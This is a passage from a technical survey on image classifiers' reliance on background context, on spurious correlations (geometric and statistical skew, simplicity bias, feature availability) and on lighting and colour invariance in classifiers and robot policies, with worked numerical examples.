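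In all of this work, a background either matches its object or doesn't. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) built ImageNet-OOC1k, a benchmark in which the degree of mismatch varies. They erased the object from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled each hole with an image-generation tool, and checked the results by eye. The backgrounds include 558 natural scenes, 533 human surroundings such as roads and tables, and 46 that fit neither group. They also built a library of 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 classes, which allows about 14 million pairings of object and background. The main experiment used 953,862 of these pairings, on 260 backgrounds.

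The distance between an object and a background is really a distance between two classes: that of the new object, and that of the object which used to be there. If the erased object was a jacamar (a tropical bird), then a television pasted into the gap is as far from the background as "television" is from "jacamar". To measure that, Bersch and colleagues look inside trained classifiers. The last layer of a classifier holds one list of numbers, or vector, for each class, and scores a class by how well the features of the image line up with its vector. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the vectors for classes i and j, the dissimilarity is

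Dᵢⱼ = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖),

which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. They computed this for ten classifiers, put the ten sets of values on a common scale, averaged them, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. For each background they then ranked the classes from nearest to furthest.

The researchers tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower at the 25 furthest ranks than at the 25 nearest, depending on the model, and 14.5 points lower on average. Pasted objects can be hard to recognise for other reasons, such as their size or a ragged outline, so the researchers adjusted for position, size and the general difficulty of each background and each cutout. The average drop shrank to 9.9 points, so perhaps a third of the raw effect comes from which cutouts happened to land at which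 distance.

The benchmark also provides backgrounds and objects separately. On backgrounds with no object in them, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Across all 35 models, about a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the missing one, compared with 2.9% by chance. Natural surroundings also helped models recognize objects that were present, since models were about 12 to 16 points less accurate on objects against plain black, white or noisy backgrounds than on the original photographs.

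The decline is an average over the 260 backgrounds. On 76 of them, accuracy rose with distance, strongly in 25 cases. The steepest declines were mostly in natural scenes, while increases were more common in human surroundings. Bersch and colleagues guess that a coral reef, for example, creates a stronger expectation about what belongs there than a living room does.

### Is the distance circular?

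The distance used to predict the classifiers' errors is itself measured with classifiers. Eight of the ten networks that define it are also among the 35 tested, so part of the decline might come from scoring those networks against distances in their own internal representations.

Bersch and colleagues checked in several ways whether overlap was producing the effect. If it were, the eight contributing networks should have fallen the most. They fell by 15.4 points on average, compared with 17.2 for non-contributing networks from the same families and 13.3 for networks from unrelated families. Networks also did not generally decline more when the distance came from their own last layer. With one network left out whose distances gave steep declines for nearly every network, the fall was 11.4 points with a network's own distances and 11.1 with other networks' distances. Bersch and colleagues also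 built new distances by training a last layer on top of each of three networks that had learned without labels. Combining these distances gave a fall of 12.0 points.

That answers the narrow worry, but a broader one remains, because every distance that produced a steady decline came from a layer trained to tell ImageNet classes apart. When the researchers measured distance by comparing example images of the classes directly, or by counting steps between the classes in WordNet (a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy), accuracy fell and then rose as distance increased. With distances from CLIP's encodings of the class names, most models' accuracy also rose again at the largest distances. The result therefore applies to distance as measured by classifiers. It does not establish that recognition gets steadily worse as a pairing gets stranger in the everyday sense, and nobody has yet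 compared these distances with human judgements of similarity.

### Object evidence that gets lost

When the background leads a network to the wrong class, the network may have missed the object, or it may have detected the object but not used that information in its answer. Bersch and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 196 patches per image and one extra vector that gathers information from all of them and produces the answer. They applied the network's last layer to each patch to see which class that patch favoured, a technique called the logit lens. If the answer was wrong but at least 20 patches favoured the right class, they counted the image as "found but lost".

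In a sample of 75,000 composites, 14.1% were found but lost, about a third of all errors. The correct class was among the network's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases, and typically came second. The object's class spread to about 142 patches by the end when the network clearly succeeded, and to about 54 in the found-but-lost cases.

A simple rule tested whether the lost evidence was recoverable. It swapped the network's first and second choices whenever the two were nearly tied and belonged to dissimilar classes, and the patches favouring the second choice were more tightly clustered. This corrected 4,277 found-but-lost images, made 456 correct answers wrong, and raised overall accuracy by 5.7 points. The thresholds were chosen on the same images, so that gain is inflated. The unchanged rule raised accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points on four other transformers, though on the smallest it made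 more correct answers wrong than it corrected found-but-lost ones.

However, most of the fall in accuracy with distance comes from images in which hardly any patches favoured the object, not from lost evidence. The analysis also covers only transformers and doesn't establish why the evidence is lost. It still bears on remedies, because a network that can't detect the object needs to learn better features, while one that detects it but still predicts another class might only need to combine its evidence differently.

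### Should a model ignore context?

Much of the work on invariance rests on an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. The right label does not depend on the background.
2. So a good model should give the same answer whatever the background is.
3. The pairing of objects and backgrounds will change when the model is in use.
4. Ignoring the background costs little when the pairing stays the same.

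If all of that holds, we should train models to ignore context.

Once someone declares the background a nuisance, the label doesn't depend on it by definition. Concluding that a model's answer shouldn't depend on it either requires assuming that the object alone provides enough evidence to settle the label. If two photographs show exactly the same white blob, one on a desk and one on a bathroom shelf, the blob on the desk is probably a keyboard and the one on the shelf is probably a folded towel. A model that ignores the background has to give the same answer for both, so it will usually get one of them wrong. The background is evidence about what an object is, even though moving the object to a different background doesn't change what it is.

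How much the pairing will change is an empirical question, but even a partial change can make context hurt accuracy. In the earlier example of a rule trained with 95% matching backgrounds, using the background beats ignoring it as long as more than about 77% of backgrounds match in use. So moderately unstable context can still be worth using if the goal is average accuracy. It is a much worse choice if accuracy on cows on beaches matters, because the background only hurts on those images.

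The evidence is mixed on whether ignoring context reduces accuracy. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images with random backgrounds. Its accuracy was 17.3 percentage points higher than an ordinary network's on such images, and 22.3 points higher on images whose backgrounds consistently came from the wrong class, but it did worse on the original photographs. They also estimate that ordinary networks need the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. That is probably too high, because they count every image that the network gets right in the original but wrong with a random background, and some of those errors must come from the cutting and pasting. In favour of ignoring context, they found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to lose less accuracy when the background changed. These networks were also better at using information in backgrounds, so they did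 not have to discard it to become more robust.

Ying and colleagues tested the trade-off with two data sets. They pasted objects from ten classes onto ten colours in one and onto ten kinds of scene in the other. Each class appeared with one background most of the time. They trained 340 networks, half on each data set, using ordinary training, several methods designed to make a model rely on the object alone, and a method of their own. One test paired clear objects with the wrong backgrounds. The other kept the usual backgrounds but degraded the objects with blur, fog, snow and similar effects.

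Networks that were better at recognising objects on unfamiliar backgrounds tended to be worse at recognising degraded objects. The correlation between the two scores was −0.938 with coloured backgrounds and −0.877 with scenes. The five methods meant to produce invariance improved recognition on unfamiliar backgrounds. Compared with ordinary training, however, all five worsened recognition of degraded objects on coloured backgrounds, and four did so on scenes. Testing only on unfamiliar backgrounds would have missed this loss.

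The correlations probably overstate the conflict in ordinary photographs. In the test with degraded objects, the background identified the class every time, so a network that ignored the object could have scored 100%. Real desks also hold mugs and lamps, so a desk in the background identifies the class less reliably. With these weaker pairings, a network would gain less from relying on the background and lose less from ignoring it.

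The two demands are also partly compatible. Ying and colleagues propose that a model should represent the object and the background separately and give the background a small but non-zero weight, as a tie-breaker. The log-odds sum already works this way, since a modest background term changes the decision only when blur has weakened the object evidence. They found that networks with more separate representations and suitable weights tended to do better on both tests. Networks they trained on extra images, some with random backgrounds and some with backgrounds alone, did better than strong existing methods on one test and about as well on the other.

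The right weight depends on how often objects and backgrounds will match in use, but the training photographs show only how often they matched in the past.

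## Why training favours the spurious cue

In the worked example, the object evidence for cows and camels was noisy, so the most accurate rule for the training distribution had to use the background. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar result for ERM in a more general setting, showing that relying on a spurious cue can lower the error on new data from the training distribution. But this can't be the whole explanation, because shape alone is enough to tell a cow from a camel in most photographs. If the object determines the label in every training image, the background adds no information, and it is unclear why a network would use it.

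### A task that should be easy

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, approached this puzzle by looking for failures in tasks that a model ought to find easy. They define an easy task by five constraints, each of which rules out a more ordinary explanation:

1. The object features determine the label perfectly, in training and in use. Otherwise the background would supply missing information.
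2. The object features have the same distribution in training and in use, so the test set can't simply contain harder cows.
3. Among images with the same label, the background is unrelated to the details of the object.
4. In training, the background takes only two values, such as grass and sand. With thousands of weakly informative background pixels, a model could add them up into a cue that is right on every training image.
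5. Object and background reach the model as separate numbers, so it does not have to disentangle them.

The simplest task of this kind has two features. Let y be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The object feature o always equals y. The background feature b is +B for grass and −B for sand, and it matches the animal in a proportion p of the training images. A linear classifier computes the score w_o·o + w_b·b and predicts "cow" if the score is positive. The *margin* on an image is the score times y, so it is positive when the prediction is right.

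Many linear classifiers get every training image right. The *max-margin* classifier is the one with the smallest weights that still give every image a margin of at least 1. It matters because gradient descent on the usual losses approaches it in the long run, under some conditions, whenever a linear rule can separate the classes. In the two-feature task it has to satisfy

w_o + B·w_b ≥ 1 on matching images, and w_o − B·w_b ≥ 1 on mismatched ones.

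Adding these gives w_o ≥ 1, so the smallest possible weights are w_o = 1 and w_b = 0. The max-margin classifier ignores the background, whether it matches in 60% of images or in 99.9%.

The simplest version of the cow and camel problem does not reproduce the failure, but a slightly more realistic one does. Nagarajan and colleagues added a two-valued "background colour" to images of handwritten digits and flipped its correlation with the label at test time. The max-margin classifier got steadily worse as the training correlation rose, although the digits alone were enough to separate the classes. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this difference from the simplest version to two kinds of skew, one in the geometry of the training images and one in how many there are of each type.

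### Geometric skew

Every cow in the two-feature task is equally easy to recognise, but in photographs some cows are half hidden or face away from the camera. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the max-margin classifier needs larger weights as the number of training images grows, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They suspect, but don't prove, that this happens because larger samples include rarer and harder examples. Mismatched images are few, so classifying them alone takes smaller weights than classifying the full training set.

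Here is how that leads to a spurious cue, with invented numbers. Suppose there are 100 training images, 95 of them with matching backgrounds, and B is 1. One animal in 50 is hard to recognise, with an object feature of only 0.2 instead of 1. The 95 matching images have an 85% chance of including a hard animal, but the five mismatched ones have only a 10% chance. In the most likely case, then, the conditions that matter are

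For a hard animal on its usual background, the constraint is 0.2·w_o + w_b ≥ 1, and for an easy animal on the wrong background, it is w_o − w_b ≥ 1.

A classifier that ignores the background needs w_o = 5. One that uses it needs only w_o = 1.67 and w_b = 0.67, a weight vector of length √(1.67² + 0.67²) = 1.80, so the max-margin classifier now uses the background. It gets every training image right, but it gives a hard cow on sand a score of 0.2 × 1.67 − 0.67 = −0.33 and labels it a camel, although the object feature alone would have given the right answer.

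Nagarajan and colleagues call this a *geometric skew*. They measure it by r, the length of the weights needed to classify the mismatched images by object features alone, divided by the length needed for all images. In the example, r is 1/5. For any easy task with B = 1, they show that the background weight lies roughly between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. As mismatched images become rarer, r falls towards 0 and the lower limit rises towards 1, which is enough to cancel a margin of 1. As r approaches 1, the upper limit falls towards 0. In the example, a single hard animal on the wrong background would remove the skew, because the smallest weights would then be w_o = 5 and w_b = 0.

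The same argument can explain failures where the nuisance is uncorrelated with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues gave nearly all their training photographs of cats and dogs a bluish tint and 0.1% of them, about 20 images, a greenish one, regardless of the animal. When every test image was greenish, the accuracy of a ResNet (a type of convolutional network) fell by at least 20 percentage points. Each photograph appeared in both the blue and green channels, at different strengths. The sum of the channels shows the animal equally well under either tint, but their difference changes sign when the tint changes. A classifier that also uses the difference gains margin on almost every training image and loses it on about 20. Accuracy fell less when 10% of the training images were greenish.

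### Statistical skew and one step of gradient descent

Even if the max-margin classifier ignores the background, training may stop long before reaching it. In gradient descent, each image pushes the weights in the direction that raises its own margin, and images with a higher loss push harder. All weights start at zero in this example, so at first every image has the same loss and pushes equally hard.

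If B = 3 and p = 0.95, the object feature is ±1 and always right, while the background feature is ±3 and right 95% of the time. The average push is 1 on the object weight and 3 × 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 2.7 on the background weight, so after one step the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2.7. Only the sign of the score affects the answer, so we can set the weights to exactly 1 and 2.7. A cow with a matching background then scores 1 + 8.1 = 9.1, while a cow with a mismatched background scores 1 − 8.1 = −7.1 and is classified as a camel. At this point the classifier is right on 95% of the training images, the same ones it would get right using the background alone.

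A much weaker correlation is enough to cause the error. After the first step, a mismatched cow scores 1 − 9(2p − 1), which is negative when the background matches in more than about 56% of images. The error also depends heavily on the size of the background feature. With B = 1 and p = 0.95, the mismatched cow would score 0.1 and be classified correctly, but only just.

Later steps correct the mistake, because mismatched images now have a higher loss. With the exponential loss, e to the power of minus the margin, and a step size of 0.1, each mismatched image contributes about five times as much to the gradient at the second step as a matching one. Matching images still outnumber mismatched ones 19 to 1, so the background weight keeps growing, but the second step increases it by only 1.7 times as much as the other weight, compared with 2.7 times at the first step.

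Pushes weaken as margins grow, so the correction slows down. With B = 1 and very small steps, training has an exact solution. The margin m on matching images obeys dm/dt = 2p·e^(−m), where t is the step size times the number of steps, so m = ln(1 + 2pt). On mismatched images the margin is ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t). The object weight is half the sum of the two margins, and the background weight is half their difference. The table shows the ratio of background weight to object weight.

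| Training time t | 95% of backgrounds match | 75% of backgrounds match |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The classifier labels every training image correctly throughout training, but the ratio shows that this accuracy is fragile. At t = 1,000 with 95% matching, the classifier mislabels a cow on sand as a camel if fog weakens the cow's object feature to less than 0.24 of its normal strength. Training a thousand times longer only lowers that threshold to 0.11.

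The background weight rises towards half of ln 19, or about 1.47. This is half the 2.94 that grass contributed to the log odds in the cow and camel example, and the factor of one half comes from the exponential loss. The context prior stays in the model and matters less over time only because the object weight keeps growing logarithmically. Nagarajan and colleagues call the imbalance in numbers that causes this a *statistical skew*. They prove that in any easy task without geometric skew, the background's share of the score falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, and it falls more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

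The network trained on Waterbirds followed a similar course. Its worst-group accuracy was very low after one pass through the data and rose with longer training. In linear models, penalizing large weights speeds up the approach to the max-margin classifier, so Nagarajan and colleagues suggest it as a remedy for statistical skew. But on Waterbirds, a strong penalty lowered worst-group accuracy, although the max-margin argument assumes a perfect fit to the training images, which that penalty prevented.

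### Separating the two skews in a network

Ordinary training sets have both geometric and statistical skew, so Nagarajan and colleagues built one with only statistical skew. They made ten copies of each of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and drew a line through every copy in one of ten colour patterns, one for each class. In this control set of 50,000 images, the line carries no information about the label. They then duplicated images whose line matched their class until matching images outnumbered the others 10 to 1. A classifier gives an image and its duplicates the same margin, so duplication doesn't change the geometry, and any extra reliance on the line must come from the statistical skew.

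A ResNet trained on the set with duplicates lost more accuracy when the line changed than one trained on the control set. A fully connected network showed the same effect on handwritten digits. Statistical skew therefore affects real, nonlinear networks. However, the ResNet trained on the control set, which had neither skew, was not completely robust. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that something specific to how networks learn representations also contributes.

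The evidence for geometric skew in networks is less direct, because margins have no single agreed definition there. Researchers instead measured how far a network's weights move from their starting values during training, and found that the weights generally have to move farther to fit more images.

### Simplicity bias

Some cues are also simpler than the object. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) call a feature simpler the fewer straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A feature is simple if one cut-off separates the high values of one class from the low values of the other, and complex if the classes alternate in bands as the value rises, so that a rule needs several cut-offs.

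In one well-known test, each image was a handwritten digit stacked on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always had a zero above a car, and the other always had a one above a truck. Four standard convolutional networks, including ResNet50, reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Shuffling the photographs among the images changed neither their answers nor their confidence, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs. This is excessive invariance, since the networks had become insensitive to the vehicle, which was half of what defined each class.

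Networks can rely on a simple feature even when complex ones are more accurate. Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks on synthetic data with one simple feature that was right 95% of the time and many complex ones that were always right. The networks scored about 95% on test data, but fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the simple feature. When trained without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%, so using the complex features would have improved their accuracy even on the training distribution. Neither averaging several networks nor training on adversarial examples solved the problem.

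Simplicity and skew each explain cases that the other cannot. In the tasks of Nagarajan and colleagues, a straight line is enough to use either feature, and the object feature is the more accurate one, so simplicity does not explain why a network would use the background. Margin maximisation predicts that a network trained on Shah and colleagues' data will use all the features, because combining the simple and complex ones would give a larger margin than the simple feature alone, but the network does not use them all. Shah and colleagues prove this failure for a network with one hidden layer, even when the simple feature has a much smaller margin than the complex one.

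*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can harm some groups even when the data are balanced and there is no obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex for a model than others. Balancing the training set would remove a statistical skew but not this problem.

### How easily a network can extract a cue

A background may also have an advantage because it fills most of the picture. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, the proportion of training images on which it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input. They raise availability by making a feature larger in the input and lower it by passing the feature through layers of nonlinear transformation, so availability is closely related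 to Shah and colleagues' notion of complexity.

Comparing a trained model with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data shows whether the model relies on a cue more than the cue's predictivity can explain. In one image test, the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the label. When the circle covered four times as much of the picture as the square, ResNet18 relied too heavily on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour was the better predictor.

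The researchers then trained ResNet18 on photographs from versions of Waterbirds in which the bird was 99% predictive of the label and the background's predictivity varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images with mismatched birds and backgrounds dropped far more than it would have for the optimal classifier. Accuracy recovered when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. Only the enlargement might have improved the information about the bird, so availability explains the recovery better than predictivity does. The effect also appeared in networks pretrained on ImageNet.

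Depth and nonlinearity made the bias worse in their synthetic data, while linear models showed little of it. They offer an explanation based on the neural tangent kernel, which approximates the training of a very wide network by a simpler regression problem. In a network with one hidden layer of standard (ReLU) units, sensitivity to a feature depends on the product a·μ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance of each class mean from the boundary, in standard deviations. A feature with μ = 2 is right 97.7% of the time and one with μ = 1 only 84.1%, but the network will be more sensitive to the less accurate feature if it is three times as large. The proof relies on several approximations, including nearly noiseless features, so the exact trade-off may not hold in practical networks.

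The finding about linear models is consistent with the gradient step above. The linear classifier there favoured the background largely because of its size, but it had taken only one step. Hermann and colleagues used noisy features that didn't allow any linear rule to separate the classes perfectly, so a linear model had a single best solution to converge to, whatever the scale of the features.

Availability is hard to measure independently of predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that its measure of availability rises with the correlation between cue and label. The measure also has problems on Waterbirds, where the surplus of landbirds acts as another shortcut, and it can miss a cue that the network learns later than another.

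### Model size and the choice of loss

Large networks may rely more on the spurious cue because they can memorise the few images that don't fit it. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this by varying model size in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. With ordinary ERM, worst-group error was high at every size. When they gave the rare groups extra weight, so that each group contributed equally to the training loss, larger models did worse. On CelebA's hair-colour task, the smallest ResNet10 then had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit every training image exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, where they varied the size of a simpler classifier on top of a fixed network, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6% and the best large one 42.4%.

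They argue that a small model can't memorise the upweighted images, so it has to find features that work for every group. A large model can use the spurious cue for the majority and memorise the remaining images, which takes less memorising than relying on a noisy object feature. Simulations support this. When they replaced the spurious feature with noise, or made the groups equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group as well.

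Geometric skew is another reason the extra weight fails. Weighting an image more heavily is like duplicating it, which does not move the max-margin classifier. Discarding images from the majority changes the geometry, and Sagawa and colleagues found that this worked much better than added weight for large models, even when it left less than 5% of the data.

Small models can fail this way too. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show that maximising the margin can make a linear model depend more on a shortcut than on a feature that fully determines the label, even when the model has no surplus capacity. They conclude that a preference for large margins is the wrong inductive bias for perception, and propose losses that encourage equal margins. This could help because, in the two-feature task, the margins on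 matching and mismatched images differ by 2B·w_b, so making them equal forces the background weight to zero.

This account is easier to test than most because researchers can change the loss while keeping the data and network the same. Puli and colleagues report that their losses reduced shortcut learning on several vision and language tasks. A correlation in the training data therefore does not alone determine how much a model will rely on it.

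### Architecture and learning rate

Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, compared three architectures by adding artificial marks to training images. The position or brightness of each mark depended on the image's class. They then tested each model with and without the marks. Convolutional networks trained at lower learning rates were less likely to rely entirely on the marks. Vision transformers ignored the real image content almost completely, especially if they had no positional encodings, which identify each patch's position in the image.

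This ranking may not hold in general. The marks were ideal shortcuts, and a diffuse, only partly reliable background could affect the architectures differently. The learning-rate result is also hard to connect with statistical skew, which predicts that smaller steps will leave *more* reliance on the cue after a fixed number of passes, at least in the linear case.

### How much carries over to photographs

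Most of this evidence comes from linear models or artificial images. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous definition, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own work. They must remove the cue to measure a skew, which they can do with a coloured line but not with the background of an ordinary photograph.

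Real networks rely more on a cue when the training set contains more copies of matching images, and they rely on backgrounds more than the statistics justify. Experiments on CelebA show that the effect of model size extends to unaltered photographs. But nobody has measured how much of the failure on a natural data set comes from each mechanism.

The extreme form of simplicity bias, in which a network learns nothing about the object, looks doubtful for photographs. The vision transformer that Bersch and colleagues examined had detected the object in many of the images it misclassified. Retraining only the last layer of a biased network can also restore much of its worst-group accuracy, which would be impossible if the earlier layers had not learned to detect the object.

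## Lighting and colour: too little invariance and too much

Researchers can cut away an object's background and paste in another, but lighting changes the object's own pixels. A network therefore can't deal with lighting just by focusing on the object, and training it to ignore lighting can also teach it to ignore colour.

### One colour, many causes

The light that reaches a camera from a surface depends on the *illumination*, the light falling on the surface, and on the *reflectance*, the share of each wavelength that the surface sends back. In the standard model that Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness*, use, the two multiply at each wavelength, and the camera's red, green and blue sensors each add up the result over the wavelengths they respond to. For a matte surface, a simpler version is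 often close enough. In each colour channel,

pixel value = shading × illumination × reflectance,

where shading depends on the angles between the surface, the light and the camera. Here are three balls, with invented numbers and the shading set to 1:

| Ball | Reflectance (red, green, blue) | Illumination (red, green, blue) | Pixel (red, green, blue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 |
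| Pink | 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 |
| White | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 1, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 |

The pixel is the same in every row, so no program could use it alone to tell which ball it came from. Adding more pixels doesn't remove the ambiguity. Even if a single light covers the whole scene and we know the shading, N pixels give 3N measurements, but there are 3N unknown reflectances and 3 more unknowns for the light. There is always more than one solution, so choosing one requires an assumption about what surfaces or lights are usually like.

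One old assumption is that the brightest pixels come from a surface that reflects all the light, so they show the light's colour. Another, the grey-world assumption, is that the surfaces in a scene average out to grey. Both are priors, and both fail in predictable directions. In a white-lit room full of red furniture, a grey-world program would infer a reddish light, correct for it and turn the furniture grey. Shiny surfaces give better evidence of the light's colour, because the full model has a second term for mirror-like reflection that doesn't contain the surface's reflectance. A highlight on a red billiard ball under a white lamp is therefore white.

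Light from separate lamps adds up, so a picture taken with two lamps on is the sum of the pictures taken with each lamp alone, as long as the camera stores raw brightness values. Ordinary JPEG and PNG files compress brightness, so the sum doesn't hold for them. *RoboLight* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this property to turn 2,800 recordings of a robot arm into 196,000 by blending recordings of the same movement under different lights. Brightening a finished photograph is a much cruder way to imitate a change in lighting, because it leaves every shadow where it was.

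### Discarding the light or estimating it

A model can become robust to lighting by discarding information that lighting alters, which data augmentation with random brightness and colour encourages, or by estimating the illumination and correcting for it. For the white ball above, a program that correctly estimates the light as (1, 0.25, 0.25) can divide the observed colour by that estimate to recover the surface colour, (0.8, 0.8, 0.8). Researchers call the ability to recover surface colour under different lights *colour constancy*. According to Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, theories of human vision commonly hold that the visual system does something similar, whereas augmentation does not involve representing the light.

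Correcting for the light keeps colour available as evidence, but a bad estimate of the light miscolours the whole scene. Discarding whatever varies with the light avoids the need for an estimate. This can remove surface colour too, though it need not. If two surfaces lie side by side under the same light, the illumination cancels from the ratio of their pixel values, leaving the ratio of their reflectances. A network that used only such ratios would be invariant to the colour of the light and could still tell a red ball from a blue one next to it.

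The choice between the two also affects which augmentations make sense. Engineers training a network to estimate the colour of the light can't shuffle an image's colours and keep the old label. Xie and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to change the light's colour in both the image and the label. The network then learns equivariance, since its output should change with the light.

Neither approach can recover colour information that is missing from the light. Under a purely red lamp, a surface that reflects only green and one that reflects only blue both look black. Dividing by the illumination doesn't help, because it divides zero by zero in the green and blue channels. Jin and colleagues found that coloured cubes could become nearly invisible under lamps of a matching colour.

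### Invariance that does not carry over

A network that has learned to ignore lighting for cars may not ignore it for toasters, even though lighting affects every kind of object in much the same way. Suppose the training photographs show cars at noon, at dusk and under street lamps, but toasters only in bright kitchens. The network could learn an early stage that normalises the light in every image, which would also work for a toaster at dusk. Or it could learn separately what cars look like in each kind of light, which would not help with toasters. Both solutions fit the training images, and the average loss in ERM does not distinguish between them. Finding out which one a network has learned requires testing it on an object and a kind of light that each appeared in training, but never together.

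Azulay and Weiss's results give reason to doubt that networks find the general solution on their own. The ImageNet networks they tested were stable under small shifts of the image mainly when the picture resembled the training photographs. If invariance to shifts is limited in this way, invariance to lighting may be too.

Xie and colleagues tested six networks built for colour constancy in this way. They rendered 20 scenes under five colours of light, with a lamp in eight positions, producing 800 images. The networks trained on half of the lamp positions and were tested on the other half. The training images included every scene and every colour of light, so only where the light fell and how brightly were new. A change in brightness alone should not affect the answer, because the networks only have to estimate the light's colour. But their average error, the angle between the estimated and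 true colours, rose from 0.12–0.79° on the training positions to 0.81–2.96° on the new ones, an increase of about 275% to 725% depending on the network.

The percentages overstate the problem. The networks had gone through the training images thousands of times, so their errors there were tiny, and some increase on new images was inevitable. Their errors on new positions are about as large as their errors on a standard set of real photographs, which average 1.58° to 2.95°. When Xie and colleagues then trained the networks on images whose brightness they had altered to cause the largest errors, the error on real photographs fell by about 5% on average. Brightness therefore seems to explain a small part of these networks' errors.

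Robots show larger effects. Jin and colleagues trained a *policy*, a program that turns camera images into movements, to stack a red, a green and a blue cube under purple light. With the lighting unchanged, it stacked all three in 14 of 20 attempts. This fell to 8 when they halved the blue component of the light, 4 when they halved the overall intensity, and 2 when they halved the lamps on the right-hand side. With so few attempts, the fall to 8 could be chance, but the fall to 2 almost certainly isn't. Across this and two other tasks, the colour change caused the most consistent drop.

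In most of the failures, the robot misjudged where a cube was, closed its gripper on nothing, and went on to stack a cube it wasn't holding. When the light came less from the right, the average error in locating the red cube grew from about 12 mm to 27 mm. Lighting can thus disturb a model's estimate of an object's position even when the object's identity is not in doubt.

In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (July 2026) reported a test with many more trials. They used a simulator to train SmolVLA, a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images, the robot's joint states and a written instruction, and outputs movements. They trained it without augmentation, then tested it on 500 attempts per set of tasks, each lit by an added spotlight with randomly chosen colour, brightness, height and width.

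| Set of simulated tasks | Normal light | Random spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 81.2% | 15.4% |
| LIBERO-Object | 89.4% | 7.8% |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 22.4% |

The random spotlights covered every hue and a wide range of intensities, so the average spotlight was harsher than any light a robot is likely to encounter in a kitchen. But SmolVLA, a small model, shares this weakness with OpenVLA, which has seven billion parameters and fell from 84.0% to 1.6% on the first set of tasks under a spotlight chosen to degrade performance. Shadows alone can't explain the drop, because the researchers switched them off in training but left them on in all the tests, including those in normal light.

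### Invariance to the wrong thing

The obvious remedy is to vary the colours in training. Watanabe and colleagues trained a second SmolVLA on images with random changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The hue could rotate by up to 180° in either direction, so a red ball could become any colour. This seemed to solve the lighting problem. Under random spotlights, the model succeeded in 77.4% of attempts on LIBERO-Spatial and 91.6% on LIBERO-Object, about the same as in normal light. However, it did somewhat worse than the first model on LIBERO-10 in normal light, at 50.2% against 58.4%.

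These scores can't distinguish a model that copes with lighting from one that has stopped using colour. The usual test of robustness changes z, keeps y fixed and checks that the output stays the same. Excessive invariance is the opposite fault, in which two images call for different answers but

f(x(y, z)) = f(x(y′, z)) for some y ≠ y′.

To detect this, someone has to change the right answer and check that the output changes with it. (Two images that a network can't tell apart, though a person can, are an example of what researchers call model metamers.)

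Ordinary training does little to prevent this fault. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, networks used only the digit in each image and ignored the vehicle. LIBERO tasks rarely require a robot to tell apart two objects of the same shape by colour alone, so a model can become insensitive to colour without scoring lower.

Broad augmentation goes further and makes colour nearly useless. If h is the hue of a ball and u is a random rotation drawn uniformly from the whole colour wheel, then h + u is also uniform for any h. The shifted hue is equally likely for red and blue balls, so its log-likelihood ratio is zero. Some information survives because the same rotation applies to the whole image. The blue ball's hue is always the same distance from the red ball's, in the same direction around the wheel, and a network could in principle use this to tell them apart. But this rule is much more complicated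 than "take the red one", and the results below suggest that the network didn't learn it.

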